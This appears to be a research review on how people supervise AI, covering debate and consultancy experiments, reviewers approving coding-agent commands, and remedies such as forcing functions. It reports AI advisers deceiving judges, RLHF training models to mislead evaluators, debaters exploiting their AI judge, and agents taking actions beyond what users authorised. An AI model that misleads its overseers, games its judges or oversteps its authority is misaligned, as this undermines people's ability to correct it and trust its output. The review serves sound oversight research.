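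The theory of vigilance explains some of what people did. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, noticed contradictions, and used quoted evidence to reach their own conclusions. But in the content checks that Sperber and colleagues describe, listeners compare a message with what they already believe. Most of Recchia and colleagues' participants knew almost nothing about Lojban or the law of evidence, so they were left with the source's reputation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", reasoning that AI is right more often than not. This participant deferred to the AI, but the choice was reasonable because they had no better evidence.

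The results also only partly fit the deference account. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to people not paying attention to the evidence, but these participants spent 20 minutes looking for it. Getting them to pay attention would not have been enough, because the AI's answer influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted what they found. This is closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, except that many participants never found the contrary evidence.

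The success of quoted evidence supports the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, since the quotes made errors easier to find. The failure of bonuses to reduce over-reliance fits this view less well, though a defender can reply that higher stakes shouldn't make much difference when further effort is unlikely to expose the error. But the view also assumes that reviewers know how likely a check is to work. Someone who overestimates this will spend time on a weak check, trust the output more because it passed, and can end up more confident in a wrong answer than someone who never checked.

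## Judging an AI that may be arguing for a false answer

Participants in the experiments on checking AI claims knew that the AI could be mistaken, but they had no reason to suspect it of trying to mislead them. Judges in research on debate do, because the experimenters may have told their adviser to argue for a false answer, and the judges can't look up the right answer. The debate experiments are the closest test of whether people are vigilant about an AI's honesty as well as its competence.

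### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that holds, the adviser with the true answer should usually win, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful. But AISI notes that in earlier trials with people, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

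*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser an answer at random, so it argues for the false one about half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give, so it argues for the false one only when its own answer is wrong.

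Because the consultant is randomly assigned an answer to support, its support is no evidence that the answer is correct. An ideal judge would ignore which answer the consultant supports and weigh its evidence and arguments, allowing for the consultant having chosen them to support that answer.

### Questions about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to act as both advisers and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Advisers could read the whole story, but judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations, with genuine quotations highlighted. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

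With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the study, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a detectable difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was poor at defending false answers.

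*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with a stronger AI adviser. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who saw only the questions and answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished debate.

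Both teams examined the cases that judges got wrong. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. This contributed to 52% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. Khan and colleagues separately counted the cases in which a judge went along with a false consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence, which made up 14% of the errors, or about 3% of all consultancies. So few of the misled judges had simply deferred, and most had weighed evidence that the consultant had selected.

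Evidence is hard to weigh when the consultant chooses what the judge sees. If the judge sees no evidence against the consultant's answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. Suppose an honest consultant can find a convincing quotation 90% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. A convincing quotation then raises the probability that the consultant is honest from 50% to only 60%. A judge who forgets that the consultant chose the quotation will be much more confident than that.

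In a debate, the opponent can supply evidence that the other side leaves out. The most common cause of error in debates was the honest debater failing to use the best evidence available, which contributed to 46% of the errors in human debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues' AI debates. More skilled debaters might therefore make this mistake less often, but a more skilled consultant would probably be better at hiding evidence.

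### Claims people already have opinions about

Judges had no opinions about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) instead used 121 claims about COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views of the disease and 34 who held sceptical ones. The advisers, all copies of GPT-4o, could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, neither of which the judges could read. Judges gave a verdict on each claim before and after three rounds of argument, so their first verdicts show how they judged without AI help.

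Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate, because Rahman and colleagues chose the debate judges from people who had already done the consultancies and favoured those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

The small average change under consultancy hides two large ones. Combining the results that Rahman and colleagues report for different groups of sessions gives these figures:

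| Consultant argued for | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| The false answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Judges over-relied on the consultant, since their accuracy fell far below their own baseline when it argued for a false answer. When it contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views did so more often (60.5%) than sceptics (39.1%). Judges were more likely to switch when the consultant argued for the true answer, doing so 74.7% of the time when it contradicted a wrong answer.

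Consultancy also made judges' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges' scores rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with a consultant and fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with a debate.

### Whether judges discounted the consultant enough

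Judges facing a consultant have to decide whether to object, so sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) apply to them too, with consultants arguing for false answers in place of faulty outputs. If consultants argue for true and false answers equally often, and rejecting a true answer is as bad as accepting a false one, the best criterion is 0.

| Consultant | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
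|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | about 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% | 1.77 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The 12% is an estimate that assumes half the human consultants argued for the true answer.

Judges trusted the human consultants and GPT-4o too much. They accepted the human consultants' answers as readily as would have been best if the consultants had been right about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-4o's as if it had been right about 61% of the time. They trusted GPT-4 too little and rejected too many true answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong signal, whereas judges could keep doubting an honest consultant because there was no lie to catch. Whether judges trust an adviser too much or too little seems to depend partly on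 how well the adviser lies.

More suspicion alone would have helped judges very little. With a criterion of 0 and the same sensitivity, their accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 76% with the human consultants, and from 60% to about 63% with GPT-4o. Judges mainly had trouble telling true consultants from false ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges could already tell the two apart with a d′ of 0.58 in their first verdicts, if a verdict opposed to the consultant's answer counts as a rejection. Three rounds of questions and answers made them much more ready to agree with the consultant, moving the criterion from about 0 to 0.66. But they became hardly any better at spotting a false consultant, as d′ rose only to 0.67.

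This assumes that the judges knew how often consultants argued for false answers. If Rahman and colleagues' judges thought the consultant was an ordinary AI adviser, they had some reason to follow it more often.

### A newer model and unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in all. The questions covered developments most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and exascale computers. The false answers were plausible and similar to the true ones in length and detail.

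Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgment and consultancy does not. In their study, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Accuracy among those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident.

The evidence for this is weaker than the two changes suggest. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably partly by chance, and might have moved back towards 50% just by answering again. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, too few to show that the nine-point difference in final accuracy was more than luck. Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though this was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion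 did not raise it further.

The benefit of debate may depend on whether the judge can trust the evidence. Final accuracy was 84–88% in the studies with verified quotations, 70% with citations that judges couldn't check, and about 58–63% in Carro and colleagues' study, where the debaters had no story or document to quote. The questions and judges also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to quotations alone. But in a test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the advisers could not use verified quotations, because those arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily.

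### Why open consultancy is hard to beat

Beating a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak test of debate, because a developer could simply let the AI choose which answer to argue for. This setup is called open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). That still appears to be true. The human experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues aren't counterexamples, because their consultants argued for assigned answers.

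The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues may be the closest thing to a counterexample. Showing raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts is much like open consultancy, and those raters did slightly worse than raters who saw only the evidence. But the comparison covers only sentences chosen because the AI was likely to be wrong about them.

A short calculation shows why open consultancy is so competitive. Let p be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the true answer, T the judges' accuracy when it does, and F their accuracy when it argues for the false one. Their overall accuracy is

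pT + (1 − p)F

T and F were 88% and 60% with Michael and colleagues' human consultants, and 83.9% and 37.4% in Rahman and colleagues' study. If judges' behaviour stayed the same as the consultant became more reliable, the results would be:

| Consultant argues for the true answer | Judges' accuracy, human consultants | Judges' accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 74% | 61% |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 70% |
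| 90% of the time | 85% | 79% |
| For comparison: accuracy with debate | 84% | 70% |

Judges are as accurate with consultancy as with debate once the consultant is right about 86% of the time in the first study and 70% in the second. A more reliable AI doesn't make judges more accurate in debate, because one side always argues for the false answer and the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would have chosen. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted every answer without reading the argument would also be right 90% of the time, which is higher than every other figure in the table.

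In practice, T and F would probably change. Judges who knew the consultant was usually right would follow it more often, and an AI that gives a wrong answer by mistake may argue differently from one assigned to defend a wrong answer.

### What a 50% rate of false advocacy leaves out

Recchia and colleagues object that ordinary consultancy misses an important danger. People who know that an AI is generally right about hard questions may trust it so much that an oversight method stops working. Ordinary consultancy misses this because its judges expect to hear a falsehood half the time, which gives them good reason to stay alert.

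The 50% rate is still reasonable because it gives researchers as many false cases as true ones and matches the starting odds in a debate. Michael and colleagues also present consultancy as a worst case of what training on human ratings might produce, but they acknowledge that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time.

How often a judge expects answers to be false matters a great deal, even if the judge is perfectly sensible. One example is a judge who has the sensitivity that judges showed towards human consultants (1.43) and for whom wrongly accepting an answer is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one.

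| False answers among those judged | Best criterion (c) | Share of false answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 76% |
| 10% | 1.54 | 21% |
| 1% | 3.21 | less than 1% |

When falsehoods are rare, this judge should almost never object. Consultancy experiments are therefore likely to overstate how many false answers reviewers would catch from a model that is usually right, even if those reviewers are as skilled and attentive as the judges in the experiments. The experiments are more useful for measuring how well people can tell false answers from true ones than for predicting how often they will object at work.

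A rare deception could do enough harm to justify much more suspicion. If 1% of answers were false and missing a false answer were 99 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the best criterion would return to 0. In 1,000 answers, the judge would then catch about eight of the ten false ones but also reject about 235 true ones. Few organisations would tolerate that many needless objections for long, so most would need reviewers or methods with much higher sensitivity.

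### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

Sensitivity can also fall because the AI changes. AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals. If they do, training on human approval may make those signals unreliable. When reviewers can't tell true answers from false ones, a model can gain their approval by showing whatever they take as a sign of truth, even if its answer is false.

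Suppose 80% of a model's true answers and 40% of its false ones include a precise-looking citation. If half its answers are true, an answer with a citation has a 67% chance of being true. Reviewers learn this and approve such answers more often, and training then teaches the model to add citations to 95% of true answers and 90% of false ones. An answer with a citation now has only a 51% chance of being true, so a reviewer who still trusts citations will approve more false answers than before.

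*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's ratings, made a model's wrong answers more convincing to its evaluators.

Khan and colleagues found a similar effect without any training. As they selected more persuasive arguments for consultants, those defending false answers benefited more than those defending true ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that the models already argued well for true answers and so had more room to improve when arguing for false ones. In debates, selecting for persuasiveness raised accuracy because the debater with the true answer benefited more. The judge in these tests was an AI, but results with human judges hint at the same pattern. When the consultants were weaker models, human judges' accuracy depended less on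 whether the consultant was defending a true or a false answer.

An opponent may therefore help keep the cues that reviewers rely on useful, since it has a reason to point out a citation that doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't protect reviewers completely. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, models learned to exploit flaws in their reward less than under standard training on an AI's ratings. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, training improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI model that judged them.

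## Approving an agent's actions over a long session

Judges in the consultancy experiments could expect a false answer about half the time. A developer supervising a coding agent, by contrast, may approve a hundred requests in an afternoon without seeing one worth refusing. Each request takes only a moment to answer but interrupts other work. One developer complained in an interview for *Let the Agent Do It?* that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

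Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1940s, such as watching a clock hand or searching images of luggage. They found that people detect less the longer they watch, and that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Detection falls over a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated. In his laboratory version of the job, people watched a clock-like dial whose hand moved in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, but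 urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. "Vigilance" here means staying alert over time, not the epistemic vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether detections fall because of lower sensitivity (d′) or a higher criterion (c). Reviews in the 1970s concluded that the criterion reliably becomes stricter over a watch, while sensitivity often stays the same. A 1995 meta-analysis found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that other researchers have since challenged this finding, partly because observers in many of the studies raised few false alarms.

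Observers may also stop paying attention for part of the watch, which can look like both changes at once. For example, a reviewer who has been reading every request might start approving half of them unread.

| | Reads every request | Reads half, approves the rest unread |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 80% | 40% |
| Safe requests rejected | 10% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.95 |

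When a reviewer approves some requests without reading them, their sensitivity seems to drop and their criterion seems to rise, even though they judge the requests they do read exactly as before. This pattern is likely in approval work because a reviewer can always click "approve" without reading. Skipping requests counts as complacency if the reviewer skips more than the agent's failure rate warrants.

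### Rare faults are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people screen artificial baggage images for targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

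The evidence on criterion and sensitivity is clearer for rare targets than for long watches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

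Part of this shift is sensible, because reviewers should object less when faults are rare, unless a missed fault does far more harm than a needless objection.

Habit and inattention may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get used to responding "absent" and do so too quickly, which seems similar to a reviewer habitually clicking "approve". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

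Approving an agent's requests is more like screening baggage than watching Mackworth's clock, because a request waits for an answer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in experiments on long watches are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays until the expert moves on. But a developer who lets the agent run and watches its output scroll past is doing something closer to Mackworth's task.

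The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on approvals, because developers rarely get feedback on every decision. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting more things as targets when real ones become scarce.

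### What a 97% approval rate shows

The best data on approvals at work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%, and the company inferred that many users were approving requests by reflex.

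A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are approving requests without reading them. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who reads everything and never makes a mistake will still approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same as one who approves them all unread. Similarly, in Anthropic's March tests, the automated check it built to replace approval requests let through 99.6% of ordinary actions from employees' sessions but stopped 83% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

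Users rejected more requests than danger alone is likely to explain. They probably rejected many because they didn't want the edit or disliked the approach.

The reason for the rise from 93% to 97% is also unclear. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of requests had probably changed as well, because users can tell Claude Code to stop asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed some commands without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

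### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

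Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands, and the published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone blocked 89% of the commands, and adding the testers' rejections would have raised this to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed.

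This is strong evidence that people working through a series of requests can approve something they should have refused, but weaker evidence about why. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so we can't separate sensitivity (d′) from criterion. Suppose testers started out rejecting 3% of safe commands, as users do with requests in general. If that rate never changed, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 requests. If it dropped to 0.5%, d′ stayed the same and the whole decline came from a stricter criterion for rejecting. If testers read fewer requests, the rate would have dropped to about 0.9%. These rates are so close that we would need a precise record of needless rejections to tell which explanation is right.

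The fall from 17% to 5% is also a comparison between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 requests when they saw it may have been faster and less careful from the start.

We also don't know how many testers would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the 86.4% who approved it didn't read it and how many read it but didn't understand the risk. The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. The checking rule predicts that people check less in that situation, so developers protecting their own work might do better.

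People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the task and allowed 94.1% of the actions it required.

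These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.66. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the best criterion would have been about 0.25, so participants were still somewhat reluctant to object. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

The comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose, because Yan described each action in plain language and participants had to judge whether it exceeded a request, not whether a command was dangerous. Still, the results fit the research on rare targets. People who saw a questionable action every two or three requests objected to most of them, while people who saw a single dangerous action among dozens usually approved it.

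Anthropic published its test to support a product change. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans, so the automated check decides most requests. The company has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't make the test's figures wrong. However, the test compares the automated check only with testers clicking through requests in a low-stakes exercise. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

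The August announcement also compares real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

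### Fading attention or a different way of supervising

Developers who stop reading requests may be supervising the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
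|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users did not interrupt less often, which suggests that they had not just stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. Two surveys give this some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards.

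Practitioners also say they read requests selectively. About three quarters of those who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. The checking rule predicts this. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and people may overestimate how reliably they notice the requests that matter. For example, most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out.

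The rise in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, so part of the shift away from it may reflect people changing a setting they never wanted. The people who kept using the product for 750 sessions may have preferred to give the agent more freedom from the start.

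People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they already had enough help. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm, so an interruption does not necessarily mean that someone caught a dangerous action.

The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or other safeguards. These developers approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These figures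 are self-reported, but developers seem unlikely to overstate how often they skip close review.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the work. Developers do seem to supervise differently as they gain experience, and this can be a good use of their time when the mistakes are in code, because they can test the result and undo a bad change. But none of these studies tested whether people watching the output would catch a planted fault, so there is no evidence that watching makes up for the requests they no longer read.

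Reviewers who watch an agent also can't prevent harm that an action does immediately. Interrupting the agent afterwards can't undo an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, though Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes.

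The gap reflects more than attention. A user may reject a safe plan to add a requirement or because they have changed their mind, so far more plans than commands probably deserve rejection. Often finding something to change may also help reviewers stay alert, because it gives them good reason to read the next plan, while a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned to expect another harmless one.

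Plans are also easier to judge than commands. Users can compare a plan with what they asked for, but to judge a command they have to work out its effects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). A good plan can reveal both problems before any work starts. Reading a plan also takes less time than reading 200 requests properly, which would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each.

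Some agents already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. But a plan doesn't settle every action that follows. An agent can run a command on the wrong folder while following a sensible plan, or it can go beyond the plan. About half the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, which approving a plan beforehand would not prevent.

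Many developers want agents to stop at selected points as well. In the same survey, 65% said an agent should consult them before it changes code that is critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% said it should do so when its instructions are unclear. Reviewers would then see fewer requests, and a larger share would deserve a close look. But the agent or its software would have to recognise those points, and if it missed one, nobody would review the action.

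## What makes reviewers check more

A reviewer who approves a dangerous command may have stopped reading, may not care enough about the result, or may not understand the command. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so a remedy that works is evidence about the cause. In the experiments so far, people resisted wrong advice better when they had money at stake and got feedback, when they saw evidence without a verdict, or when an explanation made errors easier to find. Other remedies change the timing of the advice, what reviewers are held accountable for, or what they know about the AI's mistakes.

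For each remedy, it also matters how much right advice people reject.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may never work out their own. Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to get people to check AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them, or click a button to get them.

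| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The third row follows from the others, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

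With the forcing functions, people did much better when the AI was wrong, even though they got no new information about the food. Some of the errors must therefore have come from not thinking about the meal. But the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell by only a quarter, and people still found the right one far less often than those without an AI.

People also became somewhat less likely to accept right suggestions. They got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5), but they also became more willing to reject both (the criterion, c, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, counting any answer that differed from the AI's as a rejection). These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same effects would have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

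The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer works better than having to wait. But with a 30-second pause for each request, a developer who answered a hundred requests in an afternoon would spend 50 minutes waiting. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64).

Forcing functions have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised how often people got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such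 thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested having people decide before they saw advice from a much better AI. In one experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one condition, the AI's verdict appeared beside the photographs. In another, people decided first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and then decided again.

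| Errors per 100 pairs | Verdict shown at once | Decided first, verdict shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The difference in total errors was not significant. People who decided first handled disagreements with the AI fairly well. The published percentages imply that they switched to its answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. But when they made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. Counting those cases, they gave the AI's wrong answer on 2.8 pairs in 100, compared with 2.1 among people who saw every verdict at once.

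Kokje and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. This experiment doesn't clearly fit that conclusion, because people who decided first rejected fewer correct verdicts in total. They followed a smaller share of the correct verdicts they saw, but they saw only verdicts they had already disagreed with. An organisation that copies this design would save its reviewers time, but they would never recheck errors they share with the AI.

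### Accountability for accuracy

In Skitka's flight simulator, the students who made the most commission errors tended to be those who felt the aid had let them hand off responsibility. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that some of the errors came from a lack of motivation to check, since people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for evidence they can cite.

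Accountability can also encourage deference if people are accountable for the wrong thing. The Canadian judges and lawyers, for example, doubted risk-assessment tools but favoured them because using them was professionally safer. Similarly, a company that asks reviewers to justify every rejection but no approvals gives them a reason to approve.

Requiring reasons for approvals would remove that imbalance. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve or reject it. Lumbroso proposes that people and agents record, for each important choice, what would have led them to choose differently. A reviewer might write, "I approved the deletion because the folder holds only temporary files, and would have refused if it held source code." A colleague could then check what the folder holds.

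Lumbroso illustrates the idea with software projects but doesn't test it in a controlled study. Writing reasons takes time, and people may write plausible ones for outputs they barely read. They may even believe those reasons, like the pilots who remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Accountability probably works best when someone checks a sample of the reasons against the evidence.

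### Warnings about error

If reviewers defer because they overestimate the AI's reliability, a brief warning that it makes mistakes should help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants classified fictional tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which of two colours of cell was more common. An AI labelled 60 samples for them. It labelled 50 correctly and mislabelled all ten that had one particular mix of colours.

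| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% |

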